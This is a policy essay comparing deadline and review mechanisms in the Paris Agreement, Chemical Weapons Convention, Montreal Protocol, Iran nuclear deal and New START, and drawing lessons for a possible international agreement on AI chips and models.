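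The parties could have avoided all this by writing in 2015 that each pledge must cover the five years after the last one. Some committee members now want an explicit deadline for the next round, since the last deadline was a formula spread across several decisions. An AI agreement might create a similar problem if it required governments to submit an "updated" safety plan every year without defining an update. A government could then change only the date on its plan and claim to have complied.

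### How much further the new pledges went

The early pledges looked like modest progress. In its 2025 synthesis report, the secretariat projected that the 64 parties covered would emit 17% less in 2035 than in 2019, and 6% less than they had previously promised for 2030. Of these parties, 89% set targets for their whole economy, up from 81% in the previous round.

The UN's 2026 synthesis report covers the pledges of 154 countries. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, these pledges would cut global emissions by only 6% between 2019 and 2035, or by 9% if countries also meet their conditional targets. Scientists put the cut needed to limit warming to 1.5°C at roughly 60%. A year earlier the UN had estimated a 10% cut, but it had to model the missing pledges and it still counted the United States.

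The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly Emissions Gap Report compares pledges with the cuts that are needed. The report measures cuts from 2025 instead of 2019, which makes the percentages look larger because emissions have risen since 2019. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), fully implementing the pledges would reduce emissions by 11–15% by 2035, while the most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible requires a 45% cut. Even on that path, warming would pass 1.5°C and peak at about 1.7–1.8°C before falling. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes a year, more than a quarter of global emissions in 2025.

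*The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, found that the gap between pledged emissions cuts and the cuts needed to meet the agreement's goal is larger for 2035 than for 2030. Governments promised to go further than before, as Article 4 requires, but the cuts needed grew faster than the promises. Parties can therefore strengthen their pledges in every round, as the rule requires, and still fall further behind.

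*Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from the independent research project Climate Action Tracker, estimates that warming will reach 2.6°C by 2100 if governments meet all their 2030 and 2035 targets. The project's estimate was the same before the round closed. If governments simply continue their current policies, warming will reach 2.7°C, only 0.1°C more. Some governments have set targets weaker than what their current policies will probably deliver, so they could meet them without doing anything new. This form of hollow compliance can be detected only by comparing pledges with forecasts.

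The round appeared to have worked for only a few months in 2025. UNEP's projection of warming if countries fully implement their pledges had fallen from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C in a year. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of this drop to changes in method and notes that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. The 2026 projection is back at 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

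### Citing the stocktake and acting on it

By June 2026, 143 parties had submitted new pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Progress made in implementing the outcomes of the global stocktake* (2026). Of these, 90% said that the stocktake had informed the preparation of their pledges, and 83% explained how.

Beuermann and colleagues looked more closely at 75 pledges that cover about 81% of global emissions. They used an AI model to search the documents for each of the stocktake's main requests on cutting emissions, then checked the results by hand. They counted pledges that tied an action to the stocktake separately from those that covered the same topic without mentioning the stocktake.

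| What the stocktake asked for | Pledges that tie it to the stocktake |
|---|---|
| More renewable energy and efficiency | 60% |
| Moving away from fossil fuels | 43% |
| Protecting forests and other ecosystems | 41% |
| Targets for the whole economy | 41% |
| Less coal power | 27% |
| Ending inefficient fossil fuel subsidies | 19% |
| Revisiting 2030 targets | 9% |

Governments responded most to the request that was easiest to accept. Of the 32 pledges that tied the move away from fossil fuels to the stocktake, 14 made only general statements. Kazakhstan's pledge, for instance, stressed the social and economic consequences of the transition. China, Brazil and Indonesia left out the section in which governments are meant to explain how the stocktake informed their pledges.

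Beuermann and colleagues recommend that the next stocktake set more numerical goals, because the request on renewables had numbers and did best. Their reasoning is plausible, but the effect of the numbers is hard to separate from the popularity of renewables. Many governments already wanted more solar and wind power, which had become cheap. Closing coal plants puts people out of work, so a numerical target for coal might have done no better.

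The last row of the table, the most relevant to calendars, covers the stocktake's request that governments revisit their 2030 targets by the end of 2024. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025) reports that only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated those targets by September 2025. A few more governments may have strengthened theirs without saying so, since Beuermann and colleagues found pledges that did not mention such a change. Still, the request with the nearest deadline had the least effect. It was also the most demanding, because it asked governments to reopen promises they had already made and to act on them within six years.

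### Why projected warming has fallen since 2015

Defenders of the cycle judge it by the whole period since 2015. Stiell argues in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that without UN-convened cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if governments carry out all their current pledges. Emissions growth has also slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016.

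The comparison overstates the process's success, because only some of the projections made before the agreement were over 4°C, and the 2.6°C figure depends on governments fulfilling their pledges.

Cheaper technology explains part of the fall. UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), notes that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts. It also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But the Paris calendar did not necessarily cause those policies. A government may subsidise solar panels to create jobs or reduce gas imports, and then list the subsidy in its next pledge.

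Domestic politics matters too. The United States has left the agreement twice, both times under Donald Trump. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming.

The timing of the fall gives a rough indication of how much the stocktake contributed. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for current policies has stayed within about 0.1°C since 2021, and the first stocktake did not end until 2023. Most of the fall must therefore have come earlier. The pledges governments made in 2015 and around 2020 may have contributed to it, but the stocktake could not have. UNEP's figures are consistent with slightly more progress in recent years. Its estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, partly because of the change in method, and was still 2.8°C in 2026.

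Nobody has isolated the effect of the cycle, because nearly every country joined the agreement. Beuermann and colleagues come closest by distinguishing pledges that credit the stocktake from those that only cover the same topics. For example, 72 of the 75 pledges discuss ecosystems, but only 31 connect them to the stocktake. Even so, officials can cite the stocktake in a plan that already existed, or follow its advice without citing it. Beuermann and colleagues list as an open question whether the stocktake changed national ambition or only gave existing plans "a new vocabulary".

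The influence may also run in both directions. Early pledges could have encouraged investors to build solar factories, which lowered prices and made later pledges easier. If so, the cycle deserves some credit for the cheap technology that now seems to be a rival explanation. But a long-term goal without a five-year schedule might have had much the same effect on investors.

The cycle seems to have changed governments' promises more than their actions, as happened with Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory groups. It has led most governments to write climate plans, and the plans have become more complete. The evidence that it makes governments cut emissions faster is weak.

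### Science that may miss the 2028 stocktake

A different problem for the second stocktake is that its main source of evidence may not be ready. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, finished its sixth assessment in March 2023, in time for the first stocktake. It is now working on the seventh, whose three main reports cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and how to adapt, and how to cut emissions. Governments have to set the publication schedule by consensus.

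They failed to do so at six meetings in a row, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion when the chair suspended the talks.

| Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
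| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

Under the first two timetables, every report would come out before the stocktake ends at COP33. But the stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and governments review the evidence, finishes in June 2028. Even on the fastest schedule, two of the three reports would come out after that phase, in time only for the political negotiations.

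India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of a later schedule, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). One argument for waiting is that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, so finishing in 2028 would give them about three years at most. Supporters also say that scientists should not have to arrange their work around a political event. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state objected, calling it a "travesty" that a handful of countries were delaying science that could save lives.

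It is hard to tell how much of the resistance comes from concern for the quality of the reports. A government that expects the stocktake to criticise fossil fuels would have a reason to prefer that the report on cutting emissions came out afterwards, and it could make the same arguments about workload as a government concerned about quality. Because the IPCC works by consensus, it could block the faster schedules by prolonging the argument until they became impossible.

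That may already have happened. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The panel met again online in the first days of December, with its funding about to run out. Governments approved a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. Only the budget had a hard deadline, at the end of the month, which may explain why governments settled it first.

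The stocktake will presumably go ahead on schedule whatever happens in Singapore. Governments would still have UNEP's yearly reports and a large amount of newer research, but the latest complete IPCC assessment would be more than five years old. The review has a fixed date, but the IPCC is a separate body that decides by consensus when to deliver its assessments. The parties to the ozone treaty reduced this risk by requiring regular expert assessments in the treaty itself.

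An AI agreement could do the same by requiring an expert panel to report to each review on a set date and letting the panel publish without the parties' approval. A government that disliked the findings could still dispute them at the conference, but it couldn't keep them from the other delegates. The interval between reviews would also have to suit the pace of the experts' work. A panel that needed three years to reach agreement would be of little use to a conference held every three years, as in the MIRI draft, because its evidence on AI would be out of date before the delegates read it.

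## The missed destruction deadlines of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is stricter than the Paris Agreement. It set deadlines for its members to destroy their weapons, and inspectors watched them do it. The United States and Russia, which owned nearly all of the world's declared chemical weapons, missed the final deadline by years, but both eventually finished.

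The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. All members meet in a yearly Conference, 41 of them sit on an Executive Council, and the organisation's staff carry out the inspections.

### Ten years, with one extension

Under OPCW's *Article IV*, members had to start destroying their weapons within two years and finish within ten. The treaty's verification annex, in OPCW's *A. Declarations*, adds intermediate deadlines for the most dangerous category, which includes sarin and mustard gas. A country had to destroy 1% of these weapons by the third year, 20% by the fifth, 45% by the seventh and the rest by the tenth. The slow start gave countries time to gain experience and some confidence in one another before destroying most of their stocks.

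A country that was struggling to meet an intermediate deadline could ask to postpone it, but this did not change the final deadline. It could also ask for up to five more years to finish, if it applied by the ninth year. The final deadline could "in no case" run past the fifteenth year, which made 29 April 2012 the last possible date. The negotiators added the five-year extension partly because Russia had warned that ten years might be too short, as the law professor David Koplow recounts in *Train Wreck* (2013).

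| Date | Share due | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1% | Reached in September 1997 | Not started; reached in April 2003 |
| April 2002 | 20% | Reached in July 2001 | Not started |
| April 2004 | 45% | Postponed | Postponed |
| April 2007 | 100% | Postponed to 2012 | Postponed to 2012 |
| April 2012 | 100% | 90% destroyed | 62% destroyed |
| Request for the five-year extension | | April 2006 | October 2001 |
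| Finished | | July 2023 | September 2017 |

By April 2012, Russia and the United States had each destroyed just under 25,000 tonnes of chemicals. Russia had destroyed a smaller percentage of its stockpile because it had started with about 40,000 tonnes, compared with about 28,000 for the United States.

The United States applied for its extension three days before applications closed. According to Asada (2014), in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the United States warned in its request that it did not expect to meet the 2012 date either. The treaty did not allow it to request a later, more realistic date, so it asked for 2012, and the other members agreed. That date was the official deadline for more than five years, even though one of the main owners of the weapons had already said it would probably miss it.

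The intermediate deadlines were more informative. Russia missed the first one in 2000, twelve years before the final date, so other governments learned early that it needed help. In 2002 the G8 countries set up a partnership that helped pay for Russia's destruction plants.

### Why the work took so long

In 1985, when Congress ordered the US Army to destroy its chemical weapons, officials expected the job to take nine years. In 1994 a Pentagon official told the Senate that the United States could finish within the treaty's ten years. Koplow lists how the estimates changed:

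| Year of estimate | Expected cost | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | 1994 |
| 1993 | $8.6 billion | 2003 |
| 1997 | $12.4 billion | 2004 |
| 2001 | $24 billion | 2011 |
| 2012 | Over $38 billion | 2023 |

In each of these years, the finish was between seven and eleven years away.

The work was dangerous and much of the technology was new. Some weapons leaked, and in others the liquid had partly solidified. Government auditors also blamed poor management. But two decisions by Congress probably contributed most to the final delay. One was a ban on moving chemical weapons between states, passed in response to residents' fears of an accident on the roads or railways. The Army had considered building only three incinerators on the mainland, but the ban meant that each of the nine storage sites needed its own plant.

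Some communities also objected to incinerators because of possible emissions. The National Academy of Sciences had advised that incineration was safe, but Congress told the Army to use other methods at Pueblo, Colorado, and Lexington, Kentucky. Nobody had shown that any of these methods worked on the necessary scale.

Pueblo and Lexington held about 10% of the American stockpile. The other seven sites finished by January 2012, three months before the deadline, so these two account for the entire eleven-year overrun. In 2010 the Pentagon concluded that moving their weapons to existing incinerators was the only option with a reasonable chance of destroying them by 2017, but the law forbade transporting them.

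The residents had a case, because the treaty requires members to give the highest priority to people's safety and the environment, and to follow their own national standards. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) quotes the head of a citizens' commission in Kentucky, who said that the military had chosen incineration without any public input.

Russia's main problem was money, because the Soviet economy had collapsed and Russia had to build destruction plants at seven sites. The United States gave about $1 billion and Germany almost half a billion, but the donors and Russia argued about secrecy and about who would pay for accidents. By Russia's own estimate, foreign governments delivered less than half of what they had pledged.

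The negotiators had foreseen Russia's difficulties, and a Senate report written before the United States joined called the schedule "a major challenge". The OPCW's Director-General was therefore generous in telling members in November 2011 that the reasons for the delay "were not anticipated during the negotiations".

### The decision of December 2011

The members could not lawfully grant another extension. They could have tried to amend the treaty, or used an article that lets the Conference suspend a member's rights and refer grave cases to the UN, but the Executive Council did not think sanctions were viable. The Conference instead relied on its general powers and, five months before the deadline, adopted a plan for what would happen if the three countries still destroying their stocks missed it. One of the three was Libya, where an uprising had interrupted the work.

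The decision, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), required several things of them:

- They had to finish "in the shortest time possible" and submit a detailed plan with a planned completion date.
- They had to report their progress at every regular session of the Executive Council. The Director-General would report separately, using what the inspectors had seen.
- They had to answer to the full Conference every year, and to a more thorough examination at the treaty's review conference.
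- They had to invite delegations to visit the destruction plants and to meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.
- They had to keep paying for both the destruction and its verification.

The decision contained no penalty and, as Koplow points out, avoided the words "violate" and "breach". It noted that the delays were unrelated to the countries' commitment to the treaty. The American delegation had worked for this outcome by offering detailed briefings, and in Mikulak's *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties* (2011) it promised to remain open about its progress. Russia then gave December 2015 as its planned date for completing destruction, Libya December 2016 and the United States September 2023.

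The legal deadline remained 29 April 2012, so these dates were not extensions, and all three countries were late from the following day. The treaty allowed only one extension, and the United States finished eleven years late, contrary to Rozei, who writes that it received two five-year extensions and finished more than two months early.

Iran cast the only vote against the decision, which passed by 101 to 1. Iran had suffered chemical attacks in its war with Iraq in the 1980s. It wanted the members to state that the three countries were in non-compliance, report them to the UN and set a short, fixed period for finishing the destruction. At an NPT review conference, a single objection could have blocked the text. The CWC's members also prefer consensus, but they were willing to vote.

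### Violation or managed delay

Koplow argues that the United States and Russia committed a "material breach", the legal term for violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Destruction is in the treaty's title, and the negotiators set percentages, dates and an absolute limit, so punctuality was part of what the parties agreed to. Good faith is no defence, because the legal definition does not mention intent.

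The task was not impossible either. Koplow writes that the United States could have spent more, managed the programme better or repealed the laws that kept the last weapons away from working incinerators. American officials seem to have known this, since they avoided claiming to work "as quickly as possible" and spoke instead of what was "practicable".

One defense of the missed deadlines is that the dates were only a means of eliminating the weapons, which was the treaty's purpose. Rogelio Pfirter, a former Director-General of the OPCW, said that the treaty's success need not depend on any particular date. Koplow asks how the United States would respond if Iran or North Korea excused an illegal nuclear arsenal by saying it was small. The 10% of its stockpile that the United States still held was larger than the original stockpile of any other member except Russia.

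Koplow thought the reports and visits were worth keeping, but objected to settling the matter quietly, because an arms control treaty is weaker if its most powerful members can miss its central deadline without anyone calling it a violation. He wanted the United States to admit the breach publicly and accept some consequences.

Asada, writing in the *American Journal of International Law*, reads the 2011 decision as an informal "non-compliance procedure" like those in environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. This kind of procedure is meant to bring a country back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. It can begin when a country reports that it will miss a target, and it may require a plan with a timetable. The United States and Russia had announced their delays in advance, and the decision then called for plans from both.

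The match is imperfect because environmental treaties often offer struggling countries help, whereas the 2011 decision left the three countries to pay. The Kyoto Protocol's procedure also includes a formal declaration that a country is non-compliant. Asada, who took part in the final stage of the CWC negotiations, recalls no discussion of including such a procedure. The negotiators may have thought the extension would be enough.

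Asada also considers whether the treaty's rule on safety and the environment could excuse the United States. It is unclear whether that rule overrides the deadline, and the rule would not excuse Russia or Libya. Asada and Koplow therefore disagree mostly about how to respond to a missed deadline, rather than about whether the countries missed one.

The outcome supports Asada on the practical question, since all the declared weapons are gone. A penalty would probably not have helped much, because the last American weapons could not be destroyed until engineers finished building the plants. Congress had set its own legal deadline of December 2017, then approved plans that ran years past it. If Congress, which controlled the budget, could not hold the programme to a date, a finding of breach in The Hague was unlikely to do so. Such a finding might, however, have strengthened the case in Washington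 for lifting the transport ban.

Koplow's concern about the law is harder to test. Russia also missed its planned date, by 21 months, which suggests that the softer dates were not very binding either. Rozei reports that American officials worried that Iran, Syria and Russia would use the delays as evidence of hypocrisy. But the missed deadline did not obviously deter countries from joining the treaty. The number of states outside it fell from eight in late 2012 to four by 2023. Syria joined under heavy international pressure, however, so the drop is weak evidence that the treaty kept its authority.

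### Why the countries kept going after the deadline

Other governments cannot know what a late climate pledge will contain, but they knew what was left to destroy when the chemical weapons deadline passed. Each owner had declared the weight of every chemical and the coordinates of every storage site. The United States had about 2,850 tonnes remaining at two declared sites.

Inspectors had counted these stocks and could seal the stores to detect any removal. They carried out 2,053 inspections related to chemical weapons destruction, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The Director-General could therefore tell the members how much remained without relying on the owners' statements.

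The treaty banned new production, and its members destroyed or converted all 97 production plants they had declared. Delay therefore prolonged the risk of leaks and theft, but it did not increase the amount left to destroy.

These features let the members see that the work was continuing, but they do not fully explain why the countries with chemical weapons kept destroying them. The United States wanted to get rid of its weapons long before it signed the treaty. By the early 1980s, the Pentagon considered 90% of them obsolete, and Congress ordered their destruction twelve years before the treaty took effect. Russia was more reluctant, and defectors alleged that its scientists had continued secret research on new agents, but other countries helped pay for the destruction of its weapons. A country that gains little from being late needs little punishment to keep working, so this case is not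 a hard test of whether a deadline can work without penalties.

### Weapons that nobody declared

The schedule applied only to stocks that governments had declared. Libya declared 23 tonnes of mustard gas when it joined in 2004 and was largely on course to destroy them in time until the uprising of 2011. After the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, the new government announced that his regime had kept several hundred munitions filled with mustard gas hidden while inspectors recorded good progress on the declared stock.

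Syria is the more serious case. It joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a stockpile for destruction. OPCW investigators later found that Syria had used chemical weapons multiple times between 2013 and 2018. Rozei writes that the OPCW and many governments have accused both Syria and Russia of keeping secret stocks. A government can therefore destroy its declared stockpile and still violate the convention by keeping or making other chemical weapons.

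A declaration can also be wrong by accident. Albania joined in 1994 but apparently did not realise until 2003 that it had 16 tonnes of chemical weapons in a mountain bunker. Some analysts suspect that its leaders had known all along. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a stockpile had been forgotten or hidden, and the same would be true of a company's undeclared warehouse of computer chips.

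### Shells, chips and models

An AI agreement might give governments ten years to dismantle most of their advanced AI chips or delete certain dangerous models. Chips have some of the features that kept the destruction of chemical weapons on track, but models have very few.

| | Chemical weapons | AI chips | Trained AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a government declare them? | Yes | Yes, though it may miss small clusters | Yes, but it may not know of every copy |
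| Can inspectors count them? | Yes | Yes, at declared sites | No, because copies are easy to make and hide |
| Is the total fixed? | Yes, under a production ban | Only if factories stop making them | No |
| Can inspectors confirm destruction? | Yes | Yes | Only for the copies they see |
| Does the owner lose much by giving them up? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

Growth of the stock matters most for chips. A country that declares a million chips and dismantles 200,000 in five years meets a 20% target, but if it buys 300,000 new ones in the same period, it ends up with 1.1 million, and the new ones are probably faster. A destruction schedule for chips would therefore need limits on production and purchases from the first day.

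Reported progress also depends on the unit of measurement. By April 2012 the CWC's members had destroyed 74% of their chemicals by weight but only 46% of the individual munitions and containers. Large containers are simpler to empty than shells full of explosives, so the figure by weight made the remaining work look easier than it was. A country dismantling chips could scrap its oldest ones first and report that half were gone when it had given up far less than half of its computing power. The agreement should set its percentages in computing power and have countries report the number of chips as well.

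Missing a deadline to destroy AI chips would also be more dangerous than missing one to destroy chemical weapons. Once a CWC member had declared its weapons, it could move them out of storage only to destroy them. A shell in a guarded bunker may leak, but it does not make its owner stronger, whereas a chip in a declared data centre can keep training models until it is destroyed, and inspectors who only count chips would not notice. Negotiators could follow the CWC's sequence by requiring countries to switch off and seal the chips first, then allowing several years to dismantle them. A delay in dismantling would then be tolerable, as long as the seals held and inspectors could check them.

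Sealing would not work for a trained model, because someone may already have copied it. A government could delete a model in front of inspectors on the agreed date and keep a hidden copy on another drive. This is a much worse version of the problem in Syria, because a drive is easier to hide than a stock of nerve agent and can be copied again within hours. Inspectors would have more success looking for the large clusters of chips that a country needs to run such a model at scale.

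## Treaties whose reviews can change the rules, and treaties that expire

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to improvise when three countries were about to miss the final deadline. The negotiators of three other agreements decided in advance what could change on a given date. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can bring its deadlines forward after a scientific review. The Iran nuclear deal tied changes to both dates and inspectors' findings. New START had an expiry date and could be extended only once.

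### How the ozone treaty tightens its own dates

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. At first the parties agreed only to halve CFCs by 1998 and freeze halons. Scientists later calculated that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising under those terms.

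The parties can change the terms in four steps:

1. Panels of experts review the science and the available technology. The treaty requires this at least every four years, starting in 1990.
2. A government that wants a change circulates its proposal at least six months before one of the parties' yearly meetings.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
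4. The UN notifies every party, and the change normally takes effect six months later.

The parties call this kind of change an adjustment, and no parliament has to ratify it. The treaty makes adjustments "binding on all Parties", as quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, so even a government that voted against one has to follow it.

| Meeting | Main adjustments |
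|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs to end by 1996 and halons by 1994 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs; methyl bromide to end by 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005 |
| Montreal, 2007 | Developing countries to end most use of HCFCs by 2030 instead of 2040 |
| Quito, 2018 | A few extra uses of HCFCs allowed until 2030 |

The dates are for richer countries, except in the 2007 row. Developing countries had about ten more years for most chemicals. HCFCs are weaker ozone-destroying gases that companies used in place of CFCs, and methyl bromide is a pesticide. The cap on HCFCs depended partly on how much CFC a country had used in 1989. In 1995 the parties cut that part of the cap from 3.1% to 2.8% of the country's 1989 CFC use. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cites the expert assessments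 as the basis for the decision.

Reviews must take place at least every four years, but they can happen sooner. The experts finished a second round of assessments in 1991, and the parties brought the CFC deadline forward again in Copenhagen a year later. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. The Quito adjustments took effect for Canada seven months after the meeting there, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019).

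An adjustment can cover only chemicals that the treaty already controls. To add a new one, the parties have to adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The 2016 amendment added HFCs, a family of greenhouse gases, and the United States took six years to ratify it. An AI agreement with the same two procedures could quickly lower its cap on training compute, but would need a slow amendment to address a dangerous training method that its drafters hadn't known about.

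### Other reasons the ozone treaty worked

The parties have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals controlled by the treaty. The adjustment procedure contributed to this, but it also helped a lot that few companies made these chemicals and that some of them expected to profit from the substitutes. In 1988, two years before the London meeting, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. In February 1992, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would end CFC production by the close of 1995. The parties adopted the same deadline in Copenhagen nine months later, so the adjustment partly formalized a decision that a major CFC-producing country had already made.

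The treaty also discouraged countries from staying outside by requiring its parties to stop trading in CFCs with those that had not joined. In London, the richer countries agreed to create a fund for developing countries' extra costs, with more money available if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

These factors help explain why governments were willing to act, but not why new deadlines reached every party within a year. The same companies, trade rules and fund supported the treaty's amendments, yet those took much longer to spread. China, for example, ratified the 1992 Copenhagen amendment only in 2003. This suggests that the adjustment procedure itself helped new deadlines spread faster, though amendments also added new chemicals, which some governments may have been slower to give up.

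The procedure would be harder to use for AI because a company under a lower compute cap has no obvious replacement for a larger model, whereas a company that stopped selling CFCs could sell another refrigerant. The voting rule would also be hard to copy. Originally, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. If an AI agreement weighted votes by computing power in the same way, the United States could probably block any change alone, because American companies own most of the world's advanced AI chips.

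### Five named days in the Iran deal

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The implementation plan published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gives each stage a named day.

| Day | Trigger | What was due | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | The negotiators finish | Governments endorse the deal and send it to the UN | 14 July 2015 |
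| Adoption Day | 90 days after UN endorsement, or earlier if all agree | The deal takes effect and preparations begin | 18 October 2015 |
| Implementation Day | The IAEA verifies Iran's first measures | The main sanctions relief | 16 January 2016 |
| Transition Day | Eight years after Adoption Day or an IAEA finding, whichever is earlier | Further relief | 18 October 2023 |
| Termination Day | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless the old UN sanctions have returned | The remaining UN measures end | Due 18 October 2025 |

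Implementation Day had no fixed date. It would come once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed thousands of centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and disabled a reactor. Iran finished 90 days after Adoption Day. It had good reason to hurry, because finishing would bring the sanctions relief it wanted. The tasks were also fixed, and a separate body, the IAEA, judged whether Iran had completed them, whereas in Korea the standards for transferring wartime command have kept changing.

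Transition Day had a fixed date, but it could come earlier if the IAEA found that all of Iran's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Inspectors usually need years to reach this finding, which is called the "broader conclusion". Iran stopped allowing the IAEA's wider inspections in 2021, so only the date could still trigger Transition Day. When that date came, the EU kept its sanctions in place.

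Most of the UN's own restrictions followed the same pattern. The Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) limited sales of heavy weapons to Iran for five years, froze certain assets for eight, and controlled nuclear purchases for ten. The broader conclusion would have ended the weapons limits and the asset freeze immediately. For nuclear purchases, it would have replaced the Council's approval with ten working days' notice, so inspectors' findings could also loosen a restriction without removing it.

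The date in this kind of trigger applies whether or not the parties have complied. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its enrichment limits in 2019. In October 2020 the UN restrictions on arms sales ended on schedule, although Iran held about ten times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. A "whichever is later" rule would have kept the restrictions in place, but Iran would probably not have signed a deal that made it wait for a finding that might never come.

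### Why UN sanctions returned before the end date

Resolution 2231 also contained a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the old sanctions. A participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless, within thirty days, the Council adopted a resolution to keep the sanctions relief in place.

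Under this procedure, Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions, because Britain or France could veto the resolution that would have kept the relief. But snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, after which restoring sanctions would have required a new resolution that Russia or China could have vetoed. Because of the thirty-day wait, the European governments had to give notice by mid-September to use snapback.

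Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August. They offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides could not agree on terms. On 19 September a resolution to keep the relief received four of the nine votes it needed, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed with the same four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

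The three European governments had serious grounds for wanting sanctions back. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and it had suspended cooperation with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had been exceeding some limits for six years without the three governments using snapback, so the end date best explains why they acted in August.

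An earlier expiry had prompted a similar rush. In August 2020, two months before the restrictions on arms sales ended, the United States tried to use snapback. Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected because the country had left the deal, and the attempt failed.

The end date therefore forced a decision in 2025 but did not settle the dispute. Iran declared the deal over on 18 October, and Russia and China have refused to recognise the restored sanctions. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes the United States and Iran as being in a "frozen war of rival blockades" around the Strait of Hormuz by November 2026. The expiry date explains little of the fighting, since the first attacks on Iran came before the sanctions returned.

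Snapback is a precedent for a strict fallback rule, the opposite of the MIRI draft's rule for emergency cuts. But Russia and China accepted snapback for sanctions on Iran, and they might have been less willing to accept it for a limit on themselves.

### New START's two deadlines

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the United States and Russia could extend it by up to five more. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. A limit of 800 launchers, including those not in use, made it harder for either country to expand its deployed forces quickly.

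The first deadline produced an extension two days before the treaty would have expired. In late 2020, the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia rejected the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Joe Biden took office two weeks before the expiry date and agreed to the full five years. He did not need another Senate vote because the treaty already provided for an extension.

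In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. It stopped sharing data about its forces, and the United States did the same. Inspectors had not visited since the pandemic began in 2020. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. American intelligence could still estimate how many weapons Russia had deployed, but it would have more trouble telling whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers.

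The second deadline was harder because the two governments had already used their only extension. They could negotiate a new treaty, which would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, or informally promise to keep the old limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for one year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like "a good idea", but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

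New START's expiry date allowed the United States to end the limits by not answering. Under a permanent treaty, it could still have left, but it would have had to announce its withdrawal. Russia's suspension had already damaged New START, so a permanent version might have collapsed too.

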